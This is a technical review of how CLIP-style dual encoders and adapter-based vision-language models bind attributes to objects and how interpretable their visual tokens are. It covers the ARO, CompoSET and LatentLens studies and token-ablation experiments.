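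Most models matched images to captions almost as well after Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in every caption. The contrastive loss only requires an image's caption to score higher than the others in its batch, and few of those use the same words, so a model can do well in training without learning which word belongs to which object. To address this, they fine-tuned CLIP with similar-looking images and with extra wrong captions made by swapping words in the right ones. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 71% on the attribute test.

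A model may score low on ARO because one of its encoders loses the binding between words and objects, or because both encoders keep it in forms that cosine similarity does not match. The score alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

### Probing each modality separately

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested the two encoders separately. They used synthetic scenes of two objects with known identities and colours. CLEVR has cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. PUG:SPAR has pairs of realistic animals, but the left one is always blue or grass-textured and the right one red or stone-textured, so a classifier could infer the attribute from the position. They therefore made PUG:SPARE, in which any of 12 animals can have any of eight colours on either side.

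For each kind of object, such as cubes, one linear classifier was trained to predict the object's colour from the image embedding, and another to predict it from the text embedding. CLIP stayed fixed. The test scenes contained pairs of coloured objects that had not appeared together in training.

| Dataset | Attribute read from image embedding | Attribute read from text embedding |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 96% | 100% |
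| PUG:SPAR | 99% | 99% |
| PUG:SPARE | 95% | 100% |

Koishigarina and colleagues compare these scores with random guessing, which gives 12.5% for eight colours. A stricter baseline is an embedding that records both colours without linking them to objects. Choosing randomly between the two would be right 50% of the time in PUG:SPARE and 56% in CLEVR, where both objects can have the same colour. CLIP also scores far above this baseline.

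High scores don't necessarily come from CLIP's training, however. As a control, the researchers trained new encoders to report which colours were present without linking them to objects. Classifiers on these embeddings still reached 66% for CLEVR images and 85% for text. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) tried untrained encoders on PUG:SPARE, with a harder test in which every object present had to outrank every absent one. These encoders evidently preserved some binding information, since they passed for 71% of images and about 60% of texts. CLIP passed for 88 to 96% of images and 100% of texts.

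Crowded scenes are harder for the image encoder. As Koishigarina and colleagues increased the number of objects in CLEVR from two to ten, accuracy on images fell from about 90% to about 60%, while accuracy on text stayed above 80%. In another test, the images contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half of them also contained one red sphere. The red sphere adds no new colour or shape, so a list of the colours and shapes present would not change. A linear classifier on the image embeddings detected it with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, but comparing the same embeddings with captions that did or did not mention the red sphere did no better than chance.

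Uselis and colleagues also examined how CLIP stores the binding. They found that the embedding of a scene is roughly a sum of one vector per object:

$$f(\text{scene})\approx u_{\text{red cube}}+u_{\text{blue sphere}}$$

They estimated each object's vector by averaging the embeddings of scenes that contain it. On PUG:SPARE, sums of object vectors explained up to 84% of the variation between images, while sums of separate colour and animal vectors explained up to 71%. The vector for a red lion must therefore contain something besides "red" and "lion". A classifier could still identify the objects in 85% of images after they subtracted the separate colour and animal vectors, but in only 1% after they subtracted the object vectors instead.

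### How LABCLIP lines up the two sides

Image and text embeddings can each record which word belongs to which object (the binding), even when comparing the two embeddings loses that information. In a three-dimensional example, the first number represents the scene's content, the second represents the binding in images, and the third represents the binding in texts.

| Item | Vector | Dot product with the image |
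|---|---|---|
| Image of a red cube and a blue sphere | (1, 1, 0) | – |
| Correct caption | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Swapped caption | (1, 0, −1) | 1 |

The captions differ only in their third number, which is zero for the image. If a matrix swaps the second and third numbers of each caption, the captions become (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and their scores become 2 and 0.

Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a matrix for CLIP and called the method LABCLIP. The score of an image *x* with a text *t* becomes

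$$s(x,t)=f_{\text{image}}(x)\cdot A\,f_{\text{text}}(t)$$

where *A* is a square matrix. For the largest CLIP model they used, it has 590,000 numbers, compared with 428 million in CLIP. Training works as follows:

1. Compute all the embeddings with CLIP's frozen encoders.
2. Start with the matrix that leaves every text embedding unchanged.
3. For each batch of images and captions, add a swapped version of every caption, such as "blue cube and red sphere" for "red cube and blue sphere".
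4. Adjust *A* with the contrastive loss, so that each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other captions and all the swapped ones.

The first three columns of results in the table show how often the right caption scored higher than its swapped version. The last two show how often it ranked first among all captions in the dataset.

| Dataset | CLIP | LABCLIP | All of CLIP fine-tuned | CLIP, among all captions | LABCLIP, among all captions |
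|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58% | 95% | 100% | 36% | 93% |
| PUG:SPAR | 53% | 97% | 100% | 9% | 91% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 94% | 100% | 6% | 90% |

The matrix thus gives about 90% of the improvement that fine-tuning the whole model does on the choice between two captions. It also raises the cosine between the weights of the colour classifiers learned on images and those learned on texts, from between 0.09 and 0.20 to between 0.65 and 0.78.

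### Whether the map finds the binding or learns it

A linear map cannot create binding information. If a caption and its swapped version had identical embeddings, they would stay identical after multiplication by *A*. LABCLIP's success on synthetic scenes therefore confirms that the original embeddings contain this information. But the map may have learned either a general correspondence between the modalities or a separate one for each coloured object.

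Without the added swapped captions, LABCLIP still scored 95% on CLEVR, 97% on PUG:SPAR and 90% on PUG:SPARE, which suggests that the result does not depend on adding them. This evidence is limited because CLEVR has only 192 combinations of two coloured objects, so ordinary batches already contain many captions with overlapping words, probably including some swapped pairs.

Holding out some colour–shape pairs from training is a stronger test. In the main experiments, every coloured object in the test scenes had also appeared in training, but next to a different partner. LABCLIP scored only 1.29% on a CLEVR dataset from earlier research in which some pairs, such as "brown cube", never appear in training. It scored 94.3% when Koishigarina and colleagues reshuffled that dataset so that every pair appeared in training. The map therefore learned to match the coloured objects it had seen rather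 than a general rule for binding any colour to any shape. This supports the criticism in *ABE-CLIP* (2025) that methods trained on swapped captions generalise poorly to new combinations.

CLIP may not have a general rule for combining objects and colours that the map could learn. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its objects and their colours. For new combinations of object and colour, a classifier using the predicted image embeddings recognised the separate concepts in up to 97% of cases, but the whole objects in at most 17%. If each encoder handles each combination in its own way, the map can learn little from red cubes and blue spheres about how to match a red sphere.

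The dual-encoder design doesn't prevent a model from learning such a rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small dual encoders from scratch on artificial scenes and tested them only on objects with new combinations of properties. With 400 possible objects, the models became accurate after training on about half of them. With 125,000 possible objects, performance jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training rose from 30% to 40%. Most of these scenes were lists of tokens, and the rest were simple coloured squares, so the result may not hold for photographs.

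### Photographs are a harder case

For natural images, Koishigarina and colleagues trained LABCLIP on MS COCO and made the wrong captions by shuffling nouns and adjectives. They tested it on ARO and on SugarCrepe, a benchmark whose wrong captions are fluent and plausible.

| Test | CLIP | LABCLIP without shuffled captions | LABCLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 64% | 69% | 71% |
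| ARO, relations | 63% | 59% | 82% | 81% |
| ARO, word order in COCO captions | 48% | 32% | 81% | 86% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 62% | 69% | 74% | 75% |

The gain on attributes is 6 points, compared with 37 to 44 points on the synthetic scenes. Nearly all of the improvement on ARO also depends on training with shuffled captions, so here the map does seem to learn the task from those captions.

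Part of what the map learns may have nothing to do with the image. The shuffled captions include garbled phrases such as "on a helmet man". CLIP's image embeddings have a large component in common, so the map can lower a garbled caption's score for every image at once. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) reports that GPT-2, an early text-only language model, scored 97 to 98% on ARO's word-order tests and 60% and 79% on its two Visual Genome tests by judging only how fluent each caption was. On SugarCrepe it scored 44%, so fluency is a less likely explanation for LABCLIP's 12-point gain there.

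However, when the map was trained on MS COCO, it lowered CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 56% to 46%. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that the map favours binding over the broad differences between objects. It also doesn't help with spatial words such as "beside". It left CLIP's score at 31% on What's Up, a test of spatial relations, but training the map on spatial examples raised the score to 54%.

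The probes in that study used only synthetic images, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, also measured binding in photos. Their measure is

$$\beta^*=\frac{I(O;Z\mid F)}{H(O\mid F)}$$

*F* lists the features present in a scene, *O* lists the objects (the actual combinations of features), and *Z* is the model's representation. The denominator is the uncertainty about the objects that remains once the features are known, and the numerator is how much of that uncertainty the representation removes. For a large CLIP model, classifiers recovered 68% of this binding information on CLEVR, but 46% for colours in Visual Genome photos and 40% for other common attributes. These figures use the average of CLIP's patch vectors as well as its summary vector. Photographs therefore seem to leave some binding information for a map to recover, but less than CLEVR scenes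 do.

### Newer encoders

Larger models and better training data have not solved the problem. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) tested 22 dual encoders, including SigLIP 2, on 1,776 pairs of realistic generated images. The images in each pair differ by a single edit, which changes 8% of the pixels on average. Each image has its own caption, so each pair has four image-caption similarity scores. A model passes only if both matching scores are higher than both mismatched ones, which would happen 16.7% of the time with random scores.

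The best model, a version of SigLIP 2, passed 13.9% of the time overall. When the edit gave one object a new colour, the models passed 17 to 52% of the time. When two objects swapped colours, 21 of the 22 models passed at most 5.8% of the time. The exception, DreamLIP, was trained on several detailed captions per image and passed 18.6% of the time.

Delisle and Perona conclude from the scores below 16.7% that the encoders systematically prefer the wrong assignment of colours, but encoders that ignore binding could also score this low. Suppose the score a model gives an image and a caption is the sum of one term that depends only on the image and another that depends only on the caption. The two correct pairs then have the same total score as the two incorrect pairs, so they cannot both score higher than the incorrect ones, and the model never passes. The results are therefore good evidence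 that newer dual encoders still compare images and texts much like bags of words, but not that they bind colours to the wrong objects.

NegCLIP passed 7.0% of the time over all edits. The CLIP model that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned to make NegCLIP passed 4.4% of the time, so the fine-tuning may have helped a little. Delisle and Perona conclude that training with swapped captions does not help when the image changes too, but they compare NegCLIP with a different CLIP model, which scored 7.8%, uses smaller image patches and was trained on different data.

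CompoSET measures only the match between images and texts, so these newer encoders may also contain binding information that the comparison misses. *Readout Blindness* (2026) argues that this happens with spatial relations. Its method used the encoders' outputs to estimate where two objects were in an image. It got their relative position wrong for 147 of 412 images with CLIP, but for only 36 with SigLIP 2.

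The encoder also loses much of the binding information before the comparison, when it reduces an image to one vector. Huang and colleagues tested DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, on images with 18 coloured shapes. By their measure, the summary vector contained 42% of the binding information, but a linear classifier could recover less than 1%. The full set of patch vectors contained 94%. Adapter-based models such as LLaVA pass the patch vectors to the language model, so they start with more binding information than a comparison of two summary vectors can use.

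## Reading visual tokens inside a language model

Adapter-based models such as LLaVA give their language model several hundred visual tokens per image. Training never directly compares these tokens with words. To describe a visual token in words, researchers look for similar vectors whose meaning is known. The number of tokens they can read this way depends heavily on which known vectors they use.

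### One procedure, three sets of reference vectors

Krojer and colleagues treat the main methods as versions of one procedure. It starts from *h*, the vector at a visual token's position after some layer of the language model, and a set of reference vectors *r<sub>j</sub>*, each of which belongs to a known word or phrase:

1. Score every reference vector by its similarity to the visual token, $s_j=f(h,r_j)$.
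2. Keep the reference vectors with the highest scores, typically five.
3. List the words or phrases they belong to.

| Method | Reference vectors | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest input words | The embedding table, with one vector per vocabulary entry | Cosine |
| Logit lens | The output layer's weights, one list per vocabulary entry | Dot product |
| LatentLens | Vectors from inside the language model as it processes real captions | Cosine |

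A language model normally applies its output layer to the vector from its last layer, which gives a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The *logit lens* applies the output layer to the vector from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between.

For LatentLens, Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million captions from Visual Genome through each language model. They stored at most 20 vectors per vocabulary entry at each of eight layers. Because attention in a language model is causal, the vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" also reflects the four words before it. The embedding table has the same vector for "clocks" in every sentence.

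One example is an image patch that shows part of a church tower with clocks. Krojer and colleagues don't print its nearest input words, but these could at best be something like "clock" or "tower", which wouldn't show how the two are related. The logit lens gave a few related words at a late layer, while LatentLens gave phrases such as "large tower with clocks" at all the layers shown. LatentLens can also use the stored caption to join word pieces, for example "b", "elf" and "ry" into "belfry".

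Krojer and colleagues also print all three readings for randomly chosen patches. Three of them show the typical differences:

| Language model, encoder and layer | Nearest input words | Logit lens | Top LatentLens caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, CLIP, layer 16 | him, men, Boys | minority, mostly, oya | man with balding head standing near cart |
| Llama 3, CLIP, input | planted, opies, avou | uzey, t'ôi | a vase sitting on a square table |
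| Qwen2, CLIP, layer 16 | (translate, ([, .isRequired | chantment, onUpdate | stone chimney attached to a house |

The logit lens is biased toward the next word, because that is what the output layer predicts. For one visual token in a picture of written text, LatentLens gave "couch" and the logit lens gave "potato". *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) describes another distortion, in which the logit lens read patches in late layers as commas, "a" or "in". After a component linked to the structure of text was removed, it gave words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

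### Results for 15 models

Krojer and colleagues trained nine models, combining three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B) with three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only the projector, on captions averaging 167 words. They also tested six existing models.

The evaluation used 100 random patches for each model and layer. GPT-5 received the image, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and judged the five words each method returned. A word could be concrete (naming something visible in the box), abstract (related to what is there) or global (naming something elsewhere in the image). A token counted as "interpretable" if at least one word matched in any of these ways. GPT-5 received the words without their captions, so the scores don't reflect LatentLens's longer descriptions.

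The researchers labelled 1,020 cases by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to compare methods. But each result for one model at one layer comes from 100 patches, so it has a sampling error of roughly nine percentage points either way.

LatentLens made 68% of visual tokens interpretable on average across all 15 models and all layers studied, compared with 32% for nearest input words and 24% for the logit lens. The older methods' results varied much more between models. Nearest input words worked for 34 to 62% of tokens in the OLMo models but for less than 20% in the Qwen2 models. The logit lens stayed below 25% in early layers and reached 60 to 80% in the late layers of the OLMo models.

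Existing models also differed widely under LatentLens. Molmo-7B-D averaged 86% and Molmo-72B 78%, while LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 55 to 62%. The larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B averaged only 33 to 35%. The 68% average therefore covers very different models, nine of which Krojer and colleagues built to a common design.

For four of the nine controlled models, they also tried the *tuned lens*, which learns a correction for each layer before applying the output layer. The table shows the share of interpretable tokens, averaged over layers, beside a judge model's score for each model's captions.

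| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens | Caption score (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% | 6.95 |
| Llama 3 with DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% | 4.46 |
| Qwen2 with SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% | 6.77 |
| OLMo with CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% | 6.60 |

DINOv2 learned from images without any text, yet its tokens were as interpretable as those from the other encoders. Their likeness to words must therefore come from the projector, which is trained on captions, or from structure that image and text vectors already shared. A simple projector may be enough, since replacing the three-layer projector with a single matrix in the OLMo model with CLIP changed the share of interpretable tokens by only 0.2 percentage points.

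More readable tokens don't always lead to better captions. With the same language model, DINOv2's tokens were more readable than SigLIP's but led to much worse captions. A visual token can resemble a sensible word and still lack the details that a good caption needs.

### The Mid-Layer Leap

LatentLens stores text vectors from several layers, so it also shows which layer's text vectors a visual token most resembles. In the OLMo model with SigLIP, most of the text vectors nearest to visual tokens at the input came from layer 8, although Krojer and colleagues had expected them to come from the earliest layers. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, the nearest vectors came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual token was taken from. The researchers call this pattern the *Mid-Layer Leap* and also found it in all six existing models.

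Their explanation is that the vision encoder has already done processing that a language model does in its first layers. A word enters as a fixed vector and gains context as it passes through the layers, whereas a patch vector reflects the surrounding patches from the start. Text tokens changed quickly in the controlled models, where their cosine similarity to their own input vectors often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. For visual tokens, it often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers.

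Vector length probably explains part of this stability. Each layer adds a vector to each token's existing vector, and visual tokens are often 10 to 100 times as long as text tokens. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles turns another vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but turns one of length 10 by less than 6 degrees. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this by shrinking LLaVA's visual tokens to a hundredth of their length. The early layers then changed them about as much as they changed text tokens, but the model understood images less well, perhaps partly because it had not been trained on vectors of that size.

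Studies with other methods often find that images and text match in the middle or late layers, so the leap does not establish where in the network the match occurs. Nearest neighbours can also be far apart. At layer 16, the highest cosines in some models clustered around 0.15 to 0.2 and around 0.35 to 0.4, so even the visual tokens in the higher cluster were more than 65 degrees from their nearest caption words.

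### How much of the 68% chance could explain

The rule is lenient because a token passes if at least one of its five neighbouring words fits, even if the other four are wrong. If each word had an independent 20% chance of fitting, 67% of tokens would pass, although real neighbours are not independent.

A control experiment by Krojer and colleagues indicates how high the score can get without specific readings. They tested OLMo with CLIP after only 100 training steps, when the projector had learned almost nothing. In this test, 12% of tokens passed, which they call near-random, compared with 72% normally. LatentLens searched the same captions in both cases, so its supply of everyday visual words cannot by itself produce a high score.

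In the other experiment, the model was trained only to answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. About 38% of its visual tokens still passed, although their nearest words had no overlap with those of the normal model. The passing words were a few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Because a vague word can fit many patches, a fair baseline is probably higher than 12%. The normal model's 72% is still far above a higher baseline, unlike the 33 to 35% for the two larger existing models, although a baseline from one model transfers only loosely to another.

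Generic words were also common among the accepted readings overall. The most frequent concrete matches were "black", "white", "gray" and "brown", and the most frequent abstract ones "foreground", "background" and "backdrop". About 16% of the matches were global. A global match may reflect real information in the token, since a vision encoder mixes the contents of different patches, but it is poor evidence that the token represents its own patch. A stricter test would give the judge words retrieved for a different image and count how often it accepts them.

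The exact words are also unstable. Retraining the projector from a different random start left only 2.5 of the top five words unchanged on average. The new words usually had similar meanings, so a reading is a better guide to the general meaning than to a particular word.

The judge was not given the rest of the caption, which partly balances its leniency. In 50 examples that had passed, Krojer and colleagues found that this extra text improved the reading in 64% and misled in 8%.

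Tests that count only the correct object name give much lower figures. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to LLaVA 1.5 and counted a patch only if the top word was the correct object class. At the best layer for each image, an average of 23.7% of the object's patches passed, compared with 6.5% in Qwen2-VL-2B. Some of the words that failed were more informative than the class label, such as "diam", presumably the start of "diamond", on a patterned sweater.

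### Removing an object's tokens

Reading a token does not show whether the model needs it. Neo and colleagues tested this by replacing selected visual tokens in LLaVA 1.5 with an average token, which removes image-specific information but keeps its magnitude typical. They chose photos with one small object of a given kind, and kept only those where the model named the object in the original but not when noise covered it. This excluded objects that the model could guess from the rest of the scene.

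They then asked for a description, asked whether the object was there, or asked a question such as "What is on the bed?" The percentages are the share of correct identifications that became wrong.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| On the object and directly around it | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
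| Most important by a gradient method | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of over 70%, is therefore for descriptions, with the neighbouring tokens removed too. Removing only the object's own tokens left two thirds of the descriptions correct, so some information about an object evidently spreads to nearby tokens.

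The comparison with random tokens is strong evidence that the information is concentrated around the object. The gradient method estimates how much each token contributes to answering "Yes" when asked about the object, but ablating the tokens it chose did less damage than ablating those on and around the object, even though it chose slightly more tokens. The LLaVA figures seem to come from only about 40 images. Neo and colleagues describe a set of 4,318, but all the percentages for descriptions and yes-or-no questions are multiples of 1/39 or 1/41. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same pattern. Its losses in descriptions were 83% for the object and its surroundings, 61% for the gradient method and 9% for random tokens.

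### Sink, dead and alive tokens

If an object's information sits in a few dozen tokens, many of the others may be unnecessary. Fan and colleagues examined this in LLaVA 1.5, which uses 576 visual tokens per image. They grouped the tokens at the language model's input by cosine similarity, then compared the groups across images. This gave three categories:

- **Sink tokens** are nearly identical in every image and attract large amounts of attention without carrying much content. Some arise in the vision encoder, where they have unusually long vectors. Others act as sinks only inside the language model.
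- **Dead tokens** are also nearly the same in every image, but attract little attention. They make up about 30% of the tokens and receive less than 8% of the attention that text pays to the image.
- **Alive tokens** are all the rest, about 60%. They differ between images and lie closer to the word embeddings.

Fan and colleagues found an average cosine above 0.99 between the encoder's sinks for different images. This suggests that the sinks hold little of the whole-image summary that some earlier work attributed to them. Neo and colleagues' result for unusually long vectors supports the same conclusion.

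Fan and colleagues tested whether the model needs each group by removing that group at the input and measuring performance on 12 benchmarks in four areas.

| Tokens removed | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Resisting hallucination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| All sinks | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| All dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
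| As many random other tokens | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

Removing the dead tokens did not hurt performance and made the model better at locating objects. Removing the same number of alive tokens hurt performance most on locating objects and reading text, where small details matter. Scores on general questions fell by only 1.5 points, so the alive tokens are partly redundant too.

A token can be alive without matching the name of an object. Fan and colleagues looked up the nearest input words for tokens inside labelled object boxes. Only about 2% of the tokens matched the object's label at the input, and about 10% matched after the seventh layer.

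The three categories may be specific to older encoders. According to the supplement to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, the larger LLaVA 1.5 shows the same repetitive groups, but Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL do not. The claim that 40% of visual tokens are disposable should therefore not be applied to current models without a new test.

### How tokens can be readable and still dispensable

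The two studies' results are compatible on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the only model both tested. LatentLens found 55 to 62% of its tokens interpretable, and Fan and colleagues classed about 60% as alive. Nobody has checked whether these are the same tokens. However, in early work by Krojer and colleagues, the tokens they could not interpret often shared the same nearest input words and often came from unremarkable background regions, as dead tokens would, since they are nearly identical.

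Dead tokens probably don't correspond exactly to the tokens that fail the LatentLens test. A dead token could pass by being close to "background", a word that fits many patches but doesn't describe anything specific to the image. An alive token could fail because it encodes a texture or an edge that no caption word describes.

Most of the remaining gap between 68% and 2% arises because one test is stricter than the other. LatentLens accepts any related word among five, including colours and materials, whereas Fan and colleagues required the object's label. For example, a token on a table that is read as "wooden" passes only the first test.

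Visual tokens can also be redundant. If 100 patches of blue sky are all read as "sky", every reading is correct, but the model could still identify the sky without 99 of them. In Neo and colleagues' experiment, replacing 250 random tokens out of 576 spoiled only 24% of the descriptions. So most tokens can be interpretable individually even if the model loses little when many of them are removed.

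### Whether the model uses what a lens finds

In their appendix, Krojer and colleagues respond to a reviewer's question by saying they don't know whether LatentLens readings influence the model's behaviour. They tried deleting either the interpretable or the uninterpretable tokens before captioning, but some language models behaved strangely and the results were too preliminary to report.

A word that the logit lens reads from a visual token can have no effect on the model's description of the image. In a picture of several apples, the logit lens decoded background tokens as numbers, as if they held the count. When Neo and colleagues replaced those tokens, the description stayed the same, and the numbers still appeared in the readings. They suspect that the language model produces such numbers by itself.

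Conversely, the model's answer can depend on something a token's reading doesn't contain. Fan and colleagues showed LLaVA a digit 9, small enough to fit in one patch, on a green surround. The nearest words for that patch included "nine" and "number" but no colour at any layer, and the model called the digit green. It still answered green after they recoloured the digit blue, but its answer changed when they changed the surround, so the colour in the answer came from the neighbouring patches.

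A lens can also miss information that is present. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) examines models that also generate images, and turns their internal vectors into pictures as well as words. The text readings often missed an object that the pictures showed, though in one model the logit lens also found names that the pictures did not show. These vectors were not visual tokens, but the finding suggests that a visual token may hold information even when a lens cannot read it.

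Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked how often a model gives a wrong answer even though its visual tokens support the right one. They use the logit lens to compare the right word's rank with those of its alternatives, however far down the vocabulary they all are. For a yellow car, they take the visual tokens on the car and calculate the share of other colour words that rank below "yellow". If "yellow" ranks 900th in the vocabulary, "green" 700th, "red" 1,500th and "blue" 4,000th, the score is 2/3, whereas a random order would give about 1/2. A top-five list would miss the information in this order because it would include none of the four words.

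A small classifier combines these scores across layers, and another checks whether the tokens identify the car at all. Using over 6,000 images and questions about colour, material and shape, Veikherman and colleagues estimate that the evidence for the right answer was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. Allowing for classifier mistakes, their lower bounds are 77.5% and 61.0%. Both models received the image before the question, so the visual tokens could not have picked up the answer from the question's wording.

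Increasing the model's attention to the object's region then corrected errors twice as often when the method had found evidence as when it had not. The readings therefore help predict which errors this change will correct, even though the model had failed to use that evidence in its original answer.

How strongly visual input affects the output also depends on the model. In *Understanding the Visual Projection Space of Multimodal LLMs*, Jeong and Song perturbed the projected image features in LLaVA, BLIP-2 and Kosmos-2. They found that these features dominate the output in some models, while the language model has more influence in others.

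Training can also make the tokens more readable. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, report that logit-lens maps, which show how strongly each patch supports a word such as "cat", often work poorly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. They added a term to the training loss that raises the probability of "cat" on patches inside a labelled box and lowers it elsewhere:

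$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{s\in P'}\log p(\text{cat}\mid h_s)-\frac{1}{|P\setminus P'|}\sum_{s\in P\setminus P'}\log\big(1-p(\text{cat}\mid h_s)\big)$$

*P* is the set of all visual tokens, *P′* is the subset inside the box, and *p* is the probability that the logit lens gives at the last layer. Sharper maps are expected because the loss trains them directly. The models also got better at locating objects and hallucinated less, which is more informative, while their general question answering stayed about as good. Readable tokens may have helped, but the labelled boxes also taught the models where objects are, which could improve both the maps and the answers.

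## At what depth images and text come to match

An adapter-based model sends visual tokens and words through the same layers, so researchers can look for the first layer where a picture of a giraffe and the word "giraffe" have similar vectors. In Google's Gemma models, Venhoff and colleagues found that visual tokens start to resemble text around layer 18 of 26, whereas *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) reports a match at layer 1 of 34.

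### Applying a text dictionary to visual tokens

Venhoff and colleagues connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, through a single matrix. They trained only the matrix and froze both networks, so Gemma kept the representations it had learned from text. The combined model works moderately well. It scored 39.6% on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, while LLaVA-1.5, whose training also updated the language model, scored 62.0%.

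Because Gemma didn't change, Venhoff and colleagues could examine it with Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE has learned the atoms that make up text representations at one layer, and each atom has a short written description. If visual tokens resemble text at a given layer, that layer's SAE should process them much as it processes text. They tested this with three measures.

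Reconstruction error is the average squared distance between a visual token and the SAE's rebuilt version of it:

$$E_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|v_l^i-\mathrm{SAE}_l(v_l^i)\big\|^2$$

Here *v<sub>l</sub><sup>i</sup>* is visual token *i* at layer *l*, and *N* is the number of visual tokens. A high error means the text atoms cannot represent what the token contains.

Sparsity is the fraction of the SAE's atoms that are active on a typical visual token. A low error would mean little if the SAE needed far more atoms for a visual token than for a word.

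The match of feature descriptions tests whether the active atoms relate to the picture. Venhoff and colleagues discarded atoms that were active on more than 5% of the images or more than 0.5% of the text used to describe them. They then took the three atoms that responded most strongly to each image and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions clearly matched something in the image.

As a baseline, they gave Gemma the same information in words. Each text began "Consider the following information:", followed by the answer to a question about the image and then the question.

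Reconstruction error and the fraction of active atoms fell in the middle-to-late layers, while the match of descriptions rose steeply. All three measures converged around layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the output of a vision encoder fits poorly with a language model's early layers, where the projector inserts it.

Reconstruction error is the weakest of the three measures because it also depends on vector length. Krojer and colleagues found that visual token vectors are often much longer than text token vectors. If an SAE reconstructs a vector ten times as long with the same relative accuracy, the squared error is 100 times as large. Description matching is better evidence because it checks content, though it would miss a suitable atom ranked fourth.

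*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026), which studied several designs, also found that images and text come together late when visual tokens enter with the text. In the middle layers, the visual tokens occupy a narrow cone separate from the text's, and the two cones merge by the final layers. In models that instead inject image features at each layer, images and text stay apart throughout.

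### Synthesising an image from a word's vector

Wybitul and colleagues reversed the usual procedure. Instead of starting with a photo and looking for words in its vectors, they started with a word's vector and searched for an image that matched it:

$$I^*=\arg\max_I\ \cos\big(r_l(I),\,r_l(w)\big)$$

where *r<sub>l</sub>*(*w*) represents the word *w* at layer *l* and *r<sub>l</sub>*(*I*) represents the image *I*. For the word "Jupiter", the steps are:

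1. Give the model the word as a user's message and record the vector at its position in the chosen layer. Subtract the average vector of 100 other words, such as "gondola" and "knowledge", to isolate what is specific to "Jupiter".
2. Start with a plain grey image and run it through the model. Take its patch vectors at the same layer and subtract the average patch vector of plain grey.
3. Average the results, giving more weight to patches near the centre and to patches that already resemble the word.
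4. Change the image slightly to raise the cosine between this average and the word's vector. Repeat this 600 times.
5. Show the finished image to GPT-5, which played no part in the search, and ask what it shows.

A search that can change every pixel freely often produces noise that exploits quirks of one network. To discourage this, Wybitul and colleagues built each image as a sum of layers with resolutions from 8 × 8 to 448 × 448 pixels, then randomly shifted it and added noise at every step of the search. The final step guards against any remaining exploits, since GPT-5 would not recognize Jupiter in a pattern that only fools Gemma.

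The study covered over 100 concepts at seven layers of Gemma 3 4B. In the main test, GPT-5 received a category hint, such as "What animal is in the image if you had to guess?" At layer 1, it recognised more than half of the animals, about 70% of the seasons, 50% of the activities and 30% of the celebrities. The test failed at every layer for famous people, nationalities and tasks such as "translating".

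The figure for seasons is less impressive than it looks, because a random guess among the four seasons after the hint would be right a quarter of the time. The result for animals is much stronger, since a guess would rarely be right. Animals were also the only category GPT-5 recognised reliably without a hint, at about 45% in layers 1 and 5.

Many of the synthesised images contained writing that described the concept instead of a picture of it. These images still match the text, but they show only that the model can read words in an image, not that it links those words to what the thing looks like. Wybitul and colleagues did not count these cases, though they note that the successes for objects and cities often involved writing.

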